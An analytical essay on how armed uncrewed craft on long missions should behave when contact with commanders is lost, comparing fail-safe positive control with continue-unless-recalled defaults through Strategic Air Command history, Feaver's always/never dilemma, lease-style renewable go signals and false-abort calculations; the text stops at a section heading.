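# Go signals or recall orders: what a weeks-long autonomous mission should do when it hears nothing

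## The choice that silence forces on a long mission

Navies have begun to buy armed, uncrewed craft that operate alone and far from home for long periods. Such a craft will eventually lose contact with its commanders, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when that happens. Suppose an uncrewed submarine leaves port on a 30-day mission with orders to patrol a strait and attack certain warships if they try to pass. It comes up at fixed times to listen for messages, and on day 12 it receives nothing.

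Several things could explain the silence. A part may have failed, either in the craft's own receiver or in a relay ashore. An enemy may be jamming the frequency. The headquarters may no longer exist, or it may be intact and its commanders have chosen not to renew the mission, perhaps because ceasefire talks have started. A self-test might rule out a dead antenna on board, and crude jamming may show up as noise. But nothing on the craft can distinguish a wrecked transmitter from one deliberately left off.

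What the commanders want depends on the cause of the silence. If a fuse has blown, they still want what they wanted on day 11. If an enemy is jamming, they may want the patrol more than ever, since whoever jams the strait may be about to sail through it. If they let the order lapse, they want the submarine to stop. If the headquarters has been destroyed, their wishes are harder to infer. The government may have survived and badly need the patrol, or it may have surrendered, and whoever now holds lawful authority may be unable to tell the submarine. A captain could listen to news broadcasts, watch the traffic in the strait and judge what had happened. The uncrewed submarine can only follow its default on silence, the behaviour its designers set for when no message arrives.

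### Two defaults and two errors

Under *positive control*, the mission stops unless the craft receives an authenticated go signal. A go signal is a message that authorizes the mission to proceed, once or for a further period, and authentication proves that the message comes from the authorized sender and is current. Designers can require a single go signal at a decisive point, as the US Strategic Air Command did with its bombers. If they require a series of go signals instead, they also set a silence limit, the longest time the craft may go without one. When the mission stops, the craft switches to some fallback behaviour, such as holding fire, loitering or heading home, and need not shut down.

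Under *continue-unless-recalled*, commanders grant full authority for the mission at the pier, and that authority remains in force if no message arrives. The mission proceeds until it receives a recall, an authenticated order to stop that withdraws the authority.

The two designs behave differently only when the submarine hears nothing. A submarine of either type stops if it receives a valid recall on day 12 and carries on if it receives a valid go signal, although a continue-unless-recalled craft would have carried on without one.

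| What reaches the craft | What its commanders want | Positive control | Continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A go signal | Continue | Continues | Continues |
| A recall | Stop | Stops | Stops |
| Nothing | Continue | Stops: false abort | Continues |
| Nothing | Stop | Stops | Continues: stale order |

In a *false abort*, a missing or forged signal stops a mission that the commanders still wanted. A *stale order* is one that the craft is still carrying out after its commanders would have withdrawn it. This includes cases where they sent a recall that never arrived and cases where they lost the means to send one.

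In the strait, a blown fuse could cause a false abort that leaves the passage unguarded for the rest of the month. A submarine following a stale order could sink a ship on day 15, three days into a ceasefire. Both errors can do permanent damage. Deaths cannot be reversed, and although commanders can send a craft out again after a false abort, the enemy fleet may have gone through while the strait was empty. A stale order usually does little harm, since a submarine that patrols quiet water for a fortnight after the war has ended only wastes fuel. The serious harm comes when it fires or does something else that its owners cannot undo.

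The default also determines what commanders can achieve by doing nothing. Under positive control, they can end a mission by withholding the next go signal, even if they have lost every transmitter they own. But any accident that silences them also ends the mission. Under continue-unless-recalled, the mission carries on if they do nothing, and they need a working channel at the moment they want to stop it. So a deliberate decision not to renew can explain the silence on day 12 only if the submarine is under positive control. If the commanders of a continue-unless-recalled craft had wanted it to stop, they would have tried to recall it, and a fault, a jammer or a bomb must have kept the message from getting through.

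This choice arises only when leaders have time to change their minds before a weapon reaches its target. Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning* that intercontinental ballistic missiles could not be under positive control, because nobody could recall them once they had left the silo. A bomber's flight gave leaders some hours between dispatch and attack. A 30-day submarine mission gives them weeks, which is an advantage if they can reach the craft. But that is also long enough for a war to end or a government to fall while the original order is still in force.

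### What "positive control" means to different people

The term "positive control" has a confusing history. Burr recounts that in 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system with that name for Strategic Air Command's bombers. Leaders could send nuclear-armed aircraft toward the Soviet Union on a warning, but the aircraft would not fly past certain "failsafe" locations without orders to attack. According to *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, Time magazine's account of the procedure, a crew that reached the fail-safe point without a coded order to proceed had to turn round and fly home. The control was "positive" in that an attack required an order.

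Specialists in nuclear command often use "positive control" to mean something close to the opposite. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) defines it as ensuring that nuclear weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, and negative control as ensuring that nobody can use them without explicit presidential authorization. A different author, Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, uses positive control in the same sense in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). He describes how US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, tests for it. The armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and complete every step needed to commit the weapon in time. One of the radio links involved, between airborne command posts and missile launch sites, is graded green at 99% connectivity and red below 96%.

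*Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, uses "positive control" more loosely, to mean something like firm custody. It calls for weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control" throughout their lives.

The bomber sense and the nuclear-command sense of positive control conflict when no message arrives. Suppose the president orders an attack, static blocks the message, and the bomber turns back at its fail-safe point. Strategic Air Command's positive control has worked as designed, but positive control as Hays defines it has failed, because the president ordered the use of a weapon and it was not used. In Hays's vocabulary, the fail-safe rule is mainly a device for *negative* control. The bomber sense is the useful one for setting a craft's default on silence. Under it, a craft that receives no go signal does not carry out its mission.

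### The always/never dilemma

Leaders want two things from nuclear weapons that conflict. The country must *always* be able to carry out a nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might hope to win by striking first. And there must *never* be an accidental or unauthorized detonation. Peter Feaver, a Duke University political scientist who had by then studied the subject for some thirty years, explained this conflict to a US Senate committee and, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), called it the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one half can damage the other. For example, if a president delegates launch authority to lower commanders in advance, a strike on the capital no longer disarms the country, but the risk grows that someone confused in battle will use a weapon without cause. Both requirements are still official doctrine. Cortino and Murphy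 (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the pairing as a strict requirement of the current American system and describe the two outcomes as opposed.

Feaver also distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent". A broken radio link that keeps a weapon from going off is a safe failure if nobody wanted it to go off, and an impotent one if the president did. An adversary who can count on the impotent failure has a reason to break the link.

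Choosing a default for silence poses the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Positive control, which requires a go signal to continue, favours "never" at the risk of false aborts, while continue-unless-recalled favours "always" at the risk of following stale orders. Better communications reduce both errors because the mission has to rely on the default less often. Changing only the default reduces one error but increases the other.

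It is less clear how far the nuclear case applies to a conventional torpedo. Both sides of Feaver's dilemma are so serious for nuclear weapons because a single detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilization, and an arsenal that looks unusable could invite an attack. With a conventional torpedo, the stakes are lower on both sides, but not necessarily by the same proportion. Even for nuclear weapons, Feaver thought the best balance shifted with technology and the strategic situation.

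In his testimony, he also argued that hardware matters less than the rules for using it, and that the rules matter less than the people who apply them. He said every generation of strategic leaders had understood that it would be foolhardy to take people out of the nuclear launch sequence, although the technology to do so had existed for decades. The uncrewed submarine has no people on board, so when it loses its communications link, it has only the rule to follow.

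Even so, the people ashore can undermine it. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find work-arounds that the seniors may not know about. A naval staff that has lost several missions to false aborts will probably be tempted to lengthen the silence limit until it never takes effect. The craft would then in practice continue unless recalled, though it would still officially be under positive control.

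### The craft that make the question current

All this could soon apply to Australia's Ghost Shark, an extra-large uncrewed submarine made by the defence company Anduril. In September 2025 Australia signed a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion for a fleet of them. The Defence Ministers' *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025), which announced the deal, gives the craft's purposes as surveillance, reconnaissance and strike at long range. At a press conference the following month, transcribed in the Defence Ministers' *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, called strike a critical part of the craft's role and put the first order "in the dozens". A year later, Conroy said in the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) that the craft were reaching the navy at an increasing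 rate. The same release lists sea mines and aerial drones among the possible payloads. Mines make the timing of a recall especially important, because a recall that arrives after the craft has laid them brings back the submarine but leaves the mines in place.

The number of craft also matters. If dozens of craft share one default and depend on the same transmitters, a single long outage ashore could send the whole fleet home under positive control. Under continue-unless-recalled, it would leave them all acting on orders that nobody could withdraw.

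It is hard to establish how long a Ghost Shark can stay out. The chief of the Australian navy said at the press conference that it can operate undetected "over extended periods", and Anduril's David Goodrich said that it can go "a very, very long way". The navy is the customer and Anduril the seller, and neither speaker gave a number. The three government documents give no endurance in days or range in miles, and they report no voyage that would demonstrate either. They do record three delivered prototypes and an exercise in which a Ghost Shark worked with British and American craft. The 30 days in the example are therefore an assumption. The exact figure makes little difference, because the default begins to matter as soon as a mission lasts longer than the interval between contacts.

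The United States is pursuing armed surface vessels. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes plans for craft about the size of a large patrol boat that would sail directly from the pier and carry weapons, sensors or both. In 2025 the Navy merged its large and medium types into a single program, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the plans, the large vessels would operate with crewed ships, partly as extra magazines for them. A vessel that stays close to a crewed ship could get orders from it if the link to shore fails. A submarine alone on the far side of an ocean is the harder case because it probably has no such backup.

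Contact with a distant submarine is sparse. In an article on staffing undersea craft, two US Navy officers, Landreth and Pfau, explain that light and electronic signals fade quickly in water, so the continuous control that drone pilots have over aircraft does not carry over to undersea craft. At longer range, the officers expect infrequent status updates. In their staffing model, they nonetheless assume that a person will continuously supervise or control the craft during any use of weapons, with one crew for each vehicle. They reserve full autonomy, with up to 18 vehicles per operator, for tasks that involve no weapons.

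Those two positions are compatible if the craft stays near the submarine that launched it, as Landreth and Pfau had in mind, but not on a strike mission very far from home. On such a mission, the craft must either make contact and wait for permission before it fires, or leave port with permission already granted, which can be out of date by the time it fires. American policy does not rule out the second course. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Australian announcements do not mention who must approve a strike by a Ghost Shark, or what the craft does when a scheduled contact fails.

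## How Strategic Air Command's fail-safe points worked

In the late 1950s the American nuclear deterrent consisted mostly of bombers, which are easiest to destroy while parked. Strategic Air Command (SAC) therefore wanted its aircraft in the air before a Soviet attack landed. But its warnings were unreliable, and bombers that attacked the Soviet Union because of a radar fault would start a war. The Air Force addressed this problem with fail-safe points, which let bombers take off on a doubtful warning without committing them to attack.

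### Bombers on the ground, warnings in doubt

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), traces how fast the pressure on takeoff times grew. In 1954 SAC still planned to move its whole bomber force overseas before striking. Five or six years later, about a third of SAC's aircraft stood ready with bombs and fuel on board, and most of this alert force was to take off from the United States on 15 minutes' warning.

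The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the Air Force's best estimate was that its bases would get 15 minutes' warning of a missile strike. Time reported in 1958 that SAC could get bombers airborne within seven minutes of the alarm. SAC was also designing slip-on shoes to save crews the seconds spent tying laces.

The radar line across northern Canada could give several hours' notice of bombers but was useless against missiles. The first missile-warning radars, which came into service around 1960, were expected to give 15 to 25 minutes' warning. According to Wainstein and colleagues, echoes from the moon set off their highest-level alarm at least once.

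General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, described the problem to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a top-secret note, the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958). He thought marginal early warning, slow decision-making and the lack of authority to launch the alert force had gone a long way towards invalidating the deterrent. He proposed launching early under the fail-safe rule, on which the Air Force would brief the crews beforehand. A second online copy, U.S. Air Force (1958), is dated 10 March 1956, which must be a mistake because the memorandum's serial number is CSAFM-72-58 and White mentions an instruction he gave on 1 March 1958.

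The fail-safe principle is older than the bombers. The designer assumes that a device will fail some day and arranges for the failure to do little harm. Time magazine explained the principle with the dead man's throttle on a train, which stops the train if the driver dies and lets go of the handle or pedal.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, sometimes gets the credit for applying this principle to bombers. He may deserve it, but the evidence is circumstantial. In the summer of 1951, RAND began a study of how the strike force would fare under atomic attack, to answer questions from the Air Staff, and its report has sections on warning and on shelter for alert aircraft. RAND was therefore working on the problem years before White wrote, but this does not show that anyone there invented the rule. White wrote that the Air Force had developed the concept and named no outside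 adviser. A history by Air Force Global Strike Command traces the alert force, though not specifically the fail-safe rule, to studies by SAC's own staff under General Curtis LeMay. Armed services tend to credit themselves, so neither account settles who invented the rule.

### From the alarm to the fail-safe point

Time described the procedure in 1958, and Wainstein and colleagues explain how the radio link worked. Put together, a launch went roughly like this:

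1. Radar picked up something that nobody could identify, and SAC declared an alert.
2. From an underground command post near Omaha, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, or a deputy ordered one of scores of prepared war plans. The order went out to some or all of about 70 bases.
3. The alert crews took off and headed for their fail-safe points, which varied with every mission. They did not know whether they were on an exercise.
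4. On the way, each crew called ground radio stations along the route, which would pass on a go signal if SAC headquarters had sent one.
5. A crew that reached its fail-safe point without a go signal turned round and flew home.
6. A crew that did have one checked it with base command, cross-checked the message and the frequency in case an enemy had sent it, and waited for a further order confirming the first.
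7. Only beyond the fail-safe point could the crew arm its weapons.

SAC expected most alarms to end before step 5, with a recall as soon as someone had identified the object on the radar. But the crew would still turn round if the recall failed to arrive.

This mattered because SAC did not trust its radios. In October 1957 Power wrote to LeMay that it would be "next to impossible" to redirect the strike force by high-frequency radio after takeoff. Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably overstating his case, and he was pressing for an expensive new radio system at the time. But if he was even half right, the fail-safe rule was clearly the better default, because bombers launched on a false alarm would return to base if the radios failed, whereas a rule to continue unless recalled could lead to a nuclear attack.

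Past the fail-safe point, the default reversed, and a crew with a confirmed go signal would continue to its target unless it heard a recall order.

Accounts differ on whether a recall could still have worked at that stage. According to Time, commanders could reverse the order all the way to the bomb-drop point, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the system foolproof. Wainstein and colleagues write of the 1961 war plan that there was "no way to stop it after an authentic execute order was issued". The two claims may not contradict each other, because the 1961 plan covered several commands besides SAC, and being able to radio one crew doesn't mean being able to halt a whole war plan. But Wainstein and colleagues were writing a secret history and had less reason to reassure the public than a general quoted in a news magazine, so their account is probably the safer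 guide.

### What the tests of the go signal showed

White told the Joint Chiefs that the Air Force had spent several months testing whether it could direct airborne bombers onward. The go signal, which he called the "go" word, had reached 95% of the aircraft tested, and he expected to approach 100% "in the near future" with better equipment and procedures.

Wainstein and colleagues describe what may be the same trial, with apparently worse results. SAC ran the test, code-named NOAHS ARK, between 15 November 1957 and 15 January 1958, on 12 general routes that matched those the alert force would fly in war. Headquarters sent a go code through the Air Force's global network to ground stations, and crews tried to pick it up before they reached their fail-safe points. Of 65 missions, 50 succeeded, or 77%. Missions failed mainly because crews were poorly briefed and the supporting ground facilities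 had shortcomings.

The gap between 77% and 95% may exist because White counted aircraft rather than missions, and a mission could include more than one aircraft. His figure may also include later tests, run after SAC had fixed the briefings. He did not give the number of aircraft, so nobody can tell from the memorandum which explanation is right.

The figures measure false aborts, in which a crew turns back despite an order to attack. If the president had ordered 200 bombers to attack, a 95% success rate would have sent ten of them home by mistake, and a 77% rate about 46. Neither figure measures the opposite error, in which a crew flies on without authority. White assured the Joint Chiefs that the "entire force" would turn back if no authority came, but the result he cited measured how reliably the go word got through.

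Exercises also tested the radios under favorable conditions. Reception was among the worst in the region from New England to Greenland and Iceland, which was critical to SAC's plans for striking directly from the United States. Sunspots and the aurora interfered with signals there throughout the decade. By the end of 1959, SAC believed it could probably reach any station in the area by one means or another, though Wainstein and colleagues had the impression that its communicators "always kept their fingers crossed".

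### Launching early without attacking early

The fail-safe rule appealed to White mainly because it allowed an early launch with little risk. On 1 March 1958 he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency. The memorandum informed the Joint Chiefs of this instruction without asking their permission.

The president could delegate the order to take off because takeoff did not commit the country to an attack. The order to attack came later, and in normal circumstances only he could give it. The fail-safe rule therefore delayed the irreversible decision until hours after takeoff, which gave leaders time to find out whether the alarm was real.

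White expected future warning radars to be prone to false targets. He argued that this ruled out launching missiles on an unconfirmed warning, but that bombers under the fail-safe rule could take off "without the slightest risk". That was an overstatement, because aircraft carrying nuclear weapons can crash, a crew can misread a message, and Soviet commanders might react to the bombers they saw approaching.

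SAC also separated the authority to launch from the authority to attack in its airborne command post, an aircraft from which a general could run the force if a Soviet strike destroyed the headquarters. From July 1960 the general on duty had authority to launch the alert force under positive control, but he passed the go signal to the bombers on instructions from higher headquarters. He could take over as SAC's commander only if he could not reach SAC headquarters or its main subordinate commands.

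Burr (2010) notes that the Eisenhower administration also began a program to delegate the president's nuclear-use decisions in advance, for emergencies. The program was one of the most sensitive secrets of the Cold War. It meant that some authority to attack had begun to move down the chain of command, in case the president was dead or out of reach.

### "Positive control" and airborne alert

The Air Force came to prefer the term "positive control" to "fail safe", and SAC's turning places became known as positive control points. Both terms were in use at first. Wainstein and colleagues use both for the NOAHS ARK trial, whereas White wrote only of "Fail Safe". The older name stuck with the public, helped by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), in which an attack order goes out by accident and jamming blocks the attempt to recall the bombers.

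SAC also used positive control to keep armed bombers in the air around the clock, which was called airborne alert. Burr describes the first trial, Head Start, which ran from 15 September to 15 December 1958 at Loring Air Force Base in Maine. B-52s flew a continuous route over Canada and Greenland, refuelling in flight. Headquarters sent them frequent "Foxtrot" messages that needed no answer. The crews stayed on their circuit unless they received a "no test" version of the message, which would have committed them to combat.

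A crew that kept hearing the routine test messages could also infer that its radio worked and that headquarters was still transmitting, so the lack of an attack order probably meant that nobody had given one. If the messages stopped, the crew would know that something was wrong, but it would still have no authority to attack.

Head Start was the first exercise with sealed-pit bombs, which were ready for war without anyone inserting the nuclear components. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the trial kept to a single base, so that a crash on takeoff or landing could scatter radioactive material only there. His worry was reasonable, since a B-52 had caught fire at Loring in June and another had crashed near the base in early September. Eisenhower did not allow nuclear weapons on the flights until mid-October.

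Airborne alert took a few more years to become routine. It ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, both times spilling radioactive debris. The danger was in keeping hydrogen bombs in the air for years while waiting for an order that never came. Neither crash resulted from a wrong or missing order.

### Whether a go signal would have survived an attack

White's 95% figure came from exercises in which nobody attacked the transmitters. The go signal would have mattered most after a Soviet strike, and Wainstein and colleagues give strong reasons to doubt it would have got through then.

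By March 1960 SAC had its new radio system, with four ground stations using single sideband, a technique that carries voice over very long distances. The system was highly reliable in peacetime, but nuclear explosions could black out its frequencies, and the transmitters stood at fixed sites with no protection against blast.

The people who had to give the order were even more vulnerable. In September 1960 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group counted 14 installations from which the president, the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the nuclear commanders, or their alternates, could exercise command. It calculated that some 35 Soviet missiles of the kind possible by 1964–67 would have a better than 90% chance of destroying them all. If the Soviet Union was already attacking bomber and missile bases, seven to 11 extra missiles would be enough. The president might have 25 minutes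 to decide, or no time at all. The group had "little confidence" that a decision would be made and orders would reach the forces before the high command broke down. It added that bombers under positive control would be more exposed to jamming as they neared their targets.

American forecasts of Soviet missile strength were badly inflated in these years, so the group's numbers need checking. Burr cites a 1960 Air Force briefing that predicted 125 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961, 288 by 1962 and 490 by 1963. The actual numbers were 16, 56 and 122. The Soviet Union therefore could not have fired 35 missiles at American command posts in 1961. By 1963 it had more than three times that many, and the group was writing about the years after 1963.

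The fail-safe rule would have made the loss of the high command worse in one respect. Bombers that had escaped destruction on the ground would have flown to their turning points, heard nothing and gone home during the war they were meant to deter. In Feaver's terms, they would have failed impotent. Some might have received new orders after landing, if their bases had survived.

SAC relied mainly on making the sender of the go signal harder to destroy. It put its command aircraft on 15-minute alert in July 1960, and in 42 flights without notice, they took off an average of 11.4 minutes after the order. From 3 February 1961, SAC kept a command aircraft in the air at all times.

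The Joint Chiefs proposed a more radical "explicit retaliatory doctrine", under which silence from Washington could lead to retaliation. Commanders would have had displays of warning data and nuclear explosions. If they lost touch with Washington and the displays showed an attack beyond an agreed threshold, they would have carried out a response that political leaders had approved beforehand. The Evaluation Group thought that giving such instructions to subordinate commanders would be "dangerous in the extreme" with the equipment of 1960. An accident could also cut the link, and a subordinate had no means of telling an accident from a war. The group also warned that, for anything short of an all-out attack, a president might want to change his instructions when the moment came.

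### What Soviet radar could not show

Positive control existed in the crews' orders, where the Soviet Union could not see it. What Soviet radar could show was bombers coming closer.

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American flights towards its frontiers with atomic and hydrogen bombs. It withdrew the complaint after one day's debate. By Time's count, the vote might have gone nine to one against it. The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records the votes that ended the resumed dispute on 2 May. Ten members voted for a United States proposal for an international inspection zone in the Arctic, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. A Soviet draft asking the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other countries' frontiers got one vote, with nine against and Sweden abstaining.

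Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, said the complaint looked like an attempt to keep SAC's aircraft on the ground, as "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Arkady Sobolev replied for the Soviet Union that only an end to the flights could prevent a "spontaneous outbreak of atomic war". Both dangers were real, because bombers at their bases were exposed to a first strike, but launching them might look like an attack.

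The CIA's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958) lists the arguments that Soviet media used that spring. One was that American officers might fail to recall the bombers in time. This was a misunderstanding of the fail-safe rule, under which a crew that received no go signal needed no recall. Another was that the Soviet Union could mistake a SAC flight for a real attack, a risk the rule did not address.

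According to Time, the United States denied that any SAC bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point, let alone flown past it, in an emergency scramble over unidentified radar blips. Even if this was true, the Soviet Union had no way to check it, and an officer at a radar screen could have learned very little from it about the bombers in front of him. Arctic inspection might have eased the general fear of surprise attack, but inspectors could at most have watched the aircraft, and the crews would have received the decision to attack by radio.

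Eisenhower had seen the problem a month earlier. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on an alleged overflight in March 1958, his military advisers had stressed the need to retaliate if Soviet aircraft seemed to be moving towards the United States. He thought the Soviets might feel the same and mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

Time reported that the United States put alert crews in the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that they would show up on Soviet radar. After a country has used bomber launches as a threat, it is hard to persuade the other side that later launches are only a precaution.

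### Where the precedent stops

A SAC crew needed its go signal once, at a known place, within hours of takeoff. Headquarters could predict roughly when each bomber would arrive there and concentrate on sending that one message. Even this strained the system. When SAC began feeding data on its force into a computer in 1957, the information in its control centre was an hour and a half out of date on average, and six hours at worst. A submarine on a 30-day patrol may need many go signals, so it has many chances to miss one.

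SAC's rule also relied on people to follow it. Burr cites Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that no electronic lock on the B-52 stopped a crew from arming and dropping its weapons, and that the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity amazed him in retrospect. The Air Force gave a more reassuring account in *SAC Command Post*, a documentary it made in 1963 and 1964, apparently in response to *Fail-Safe* and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The documentary presents an unauthorized launch as practically impossible, because crews had to authenticate their orders and act together. Burr points out that it plays down how far bomber crews could have used their weapons on their own initiative. There is no evidence that the Air Force ever showed it. Burr suspects that a film about readiness for nuclear war no longer suited President Johnson, who was trying to steady relations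 with Moscow.

Designers can build the rule into an uncrewed craft more firmly than SAC could build it into a B-52, and there is no crew aboard who might be tempted to break it. But a crew could also query an order that made no sense, or work out that a garbled message was probably a test. However, badly briefed crews were one of the main reasons NOAHS ARK missions failed.

SAC placed the fail-safe points outside enemy territory, where a bomber still had enough fuel to reach a friendly base. Turning back was therefore the obvious fallback and, in peacetime, a fairly safe one. A bomber also had too little fuel to circle for days waiting for better reception, so it had to turn back if no order came. A submarine can wait that long, so besides reserving enough energy for the voyage home, its designers have to decide whether it should return after one missed message or hold its fire and keep listening.

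## Go signals that must be renewed

A bomber crew needed only one go signal because the whole flight lasted hours. For a month-long patrol, designers can still require a go signal but make each one expire. The submarine leaves port with authority for a fixed period, the silence limit, and each authenticated go signal it receives restarts that period. If the period ends before another signal arrives, the authority lapses.

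Suppose the submarine in the strait listens at noon each day and has a silence limit of three days. It receives a go signal on day 9 and nothing on days 10 and 11. A signal at noon on day 12 would extend its authority to day 15, but if none arrives, its authority ends. Commanders who want the patrol to continue therefore have three chances to reach the submarine.

### Authority as a lease

Computer scientists solved a close relative of this problem in the 1980s. Networked workstations keep local copies of files so they do not have to ask a central server every time. If someone changes the original, the copies are out of date, and the server cannot warn a workstation that has lost its connection. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed giving each copy a time limit, called a lease, after which the workstation may no longer rely on the copy unless it has renewed the lease.

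Their example is a ten-second lease on a typesetting program. The workstation can run its copy without checking with the server until the lease expires, and after that it must check first. If someone wants to install a new version during the lease, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them does not answer, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change.

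A renewable go signal works like a lease on a file, except that commanders take the server's place and grant permission to attack. They can send a recall, just as the server can request approval. If the recall gets no answer, they wait for the permission to expire.

The main advantage is that commanders can know when the craft's authority has ended without hearing from it. Suppose headquarters sends a go signal at noon on day 9, and an hour later the government decides to end the patrol. Nobody ashore knows whether the submarine received that last signal, but its authority expires at noon on day 12 if it did and sooner if it didn't. So after noon on day 12, plus a margin, the government can promise the other side that the submarine has no authority to attack. The submarine never has to transmit, which could give away its position. The margin must cover any torpedo fired just before noon that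 is still in the water.

The same reasoning helps a government that has lost its records. A file server that restarts after a crash may not know which leases it had granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server records only the length of the longest lease it has granted, and after a restart it waits that long before changing anything. Likewise, if a replacement headquarters knows that no craft in the fleet has a silence limit above three days, it can wait three days and be confident that every old order has lapsed, provided that nobody else is still sending renewals.

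For files that many machines share, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server periodically broadcast one extension to every machine. When a file is about to change, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast. A navy with dozens of submarines could likewise renew all their go signals in one message and leave out any submarine it wanted to stop.

On this model, continue-unless-recalled is a lease that never expires. Gray and Cheriton describe the Andrew file system, whose prototype overloaded the server by checking with it every time a file was used. The revised version in effect granted infinite leases and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a connection failed, a workstation could keep using an out-of-date file without any sign of trouble, so the builders made it check in every ten minutes to limit the damage.

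The comparison is weakest on the consequences of an early lapse. A file lease that lapses early causes a little extra network traffic, which is why Gray and Cheriton could recommend terms as short as ten seconds. They write that failures under leases affect "performance, not correctness". If a navy's go signal lapses early, the loss of performance might mean that an enemy fleet gets through the strait.

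### What can break the clock

All of this depends on the craft stopping on time. Gray and Cheriton therefore give the holder a shorter term than the server counts. In the submarine's case:

*t*(craft) = max(0, *t*(headquarters) − *d* − ε)

Here *d* is the time a signal takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. Suppose headquarters counts 72 hours from sending, the signal spends two hours in relays, and the allowance is one minute. The submarine must then stop 69 hours and 59 minutes after it receives the signal, which it can work out only if the signal includes the time it was sent. A craft that counted 72 hours from receipt would overrun by two hours, or by a day if the message had sat in a relay for a day. Designers would also have to set the limit a little beyond the third contact, or a punctual signal would arrive just too late.

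If the craft's clock runs slow or the one ashore runs fast, the craft can end up following stale orders, still using its authority after headquarters believes it has ended. The opposite errors do not cause stale orders and are only a nuisance in a file system, but on a patrol they could cause a false abort.

Ordinary clock drift is easy to allow for. A submarine whose clock lost one second a day would overrun a three-day limit by three seconds, and Gray and Cheriton's method requires only a known bound on the drift. If the clock has stopped or somebody has altered it, there is no known bound on its error.

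The Aerospace Corporation's *Affect the watchdog timer onboard the satellite*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, lists timer values among the things an intruder might change through a spacecraft's legitimate update channels. A watchdog timer forces some protective action unless working software keeps resetting it. Other guidance from the Aerospace Corporation recommends that spacecraft keep their emergency software in hardware-protected memory that nobody can modify, and have a fault-tolerant, trusted source of time. The same advice would suit a silence limit. If officers ashore can lengthen the limit by radio, so can anyone who steals their credentials. Fixing it before departure prevents this, but the navy then cannot extend it when there is a good reason to.

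A working clock is also useless if the software can ignore it. A file lease doesn't physically prevent a workstation from using its copy after the term ends. Gray and Cheriton assume that the workstation's software checks first, and they exclude machines that misbehave in arbitrary ways. On an armed submarine, if one program both chooses targets and checks the clock, a single bug could defeat the cut-off. A separate circuit that has its own clock and can cut power to the weapon release would be much harder to bypass.

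NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft that lacked such a backup. Engineers had written a patch for its defective countdown timer but left the patch out of a software update they sent during the flight. They had also planned an independent watchdog timer but lacked the resources to build it. The thrusters kept firing after the time set for shutdown, which ended the mission.

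### How many missed contacts to allow

Even if the clock and the cut-off both work, a renewable go signal could abort missions that the commanders still wanted. The following figures only illustrate how often this might happen. They assume 30 daily contacts, each with a 95% chance of success whatever happened the day before. The 95% comes from the Air Force's report on its "go" word to bombers and is not an estimate for submarines.

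If a single missed contact ends the mission, the submarine has to make contact 30 times in a row. At 95% per contact, the chance of that is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Nearly four missions in five would end in a false abort, even though most people would call the link reliable.

Requiring three misses in a row cuts the share of missions that would abort to about 0.3%. The chance that three particular contacts all fail is 0.05³, or 0.000125. A run of three can begin on any of 28 days, which gives 0.0035, and correcting for overlapping runs lowers this to about 0.0033.

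That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose instead that contacts still succeed 95% of the time on average, but every miss is part of an outage that lasts exactly three days, and outages begin at random.

| Misses in a row that end the mission | False aborts if misses are independent | False aborts if misses come in three-day outages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 43% |
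| Two | 7% | 41% |
| Three | 0.3% | 39% |

With three-day outages, the lenient rule does hardly better than the strict one, because one outage aborts every mission it covers. The lenient rule's abort rate is more than a hundred times what the calculation assuming independent failures gave, although the link's average reliability is the same. A navy that chooses its silence limit from the daily success rate alone could therefore be badly wrong. It also needs to know how long outages last and how much harm a stale order could do in the extra time a longer limit allows.

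Assuming that failures are independent is even more misleading for a fleet. With 24 submarines always at sea, the calculation predicts about one false abort a year, but a three-day failure of their shared transmitter would abort all 24 missions together. Shared causes are common in practice. For example, the poor briefings and faulty ground facilities that spoiled Strategic Air Command's tests could each affect many crews at once.

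### Voyager's command-loss timer

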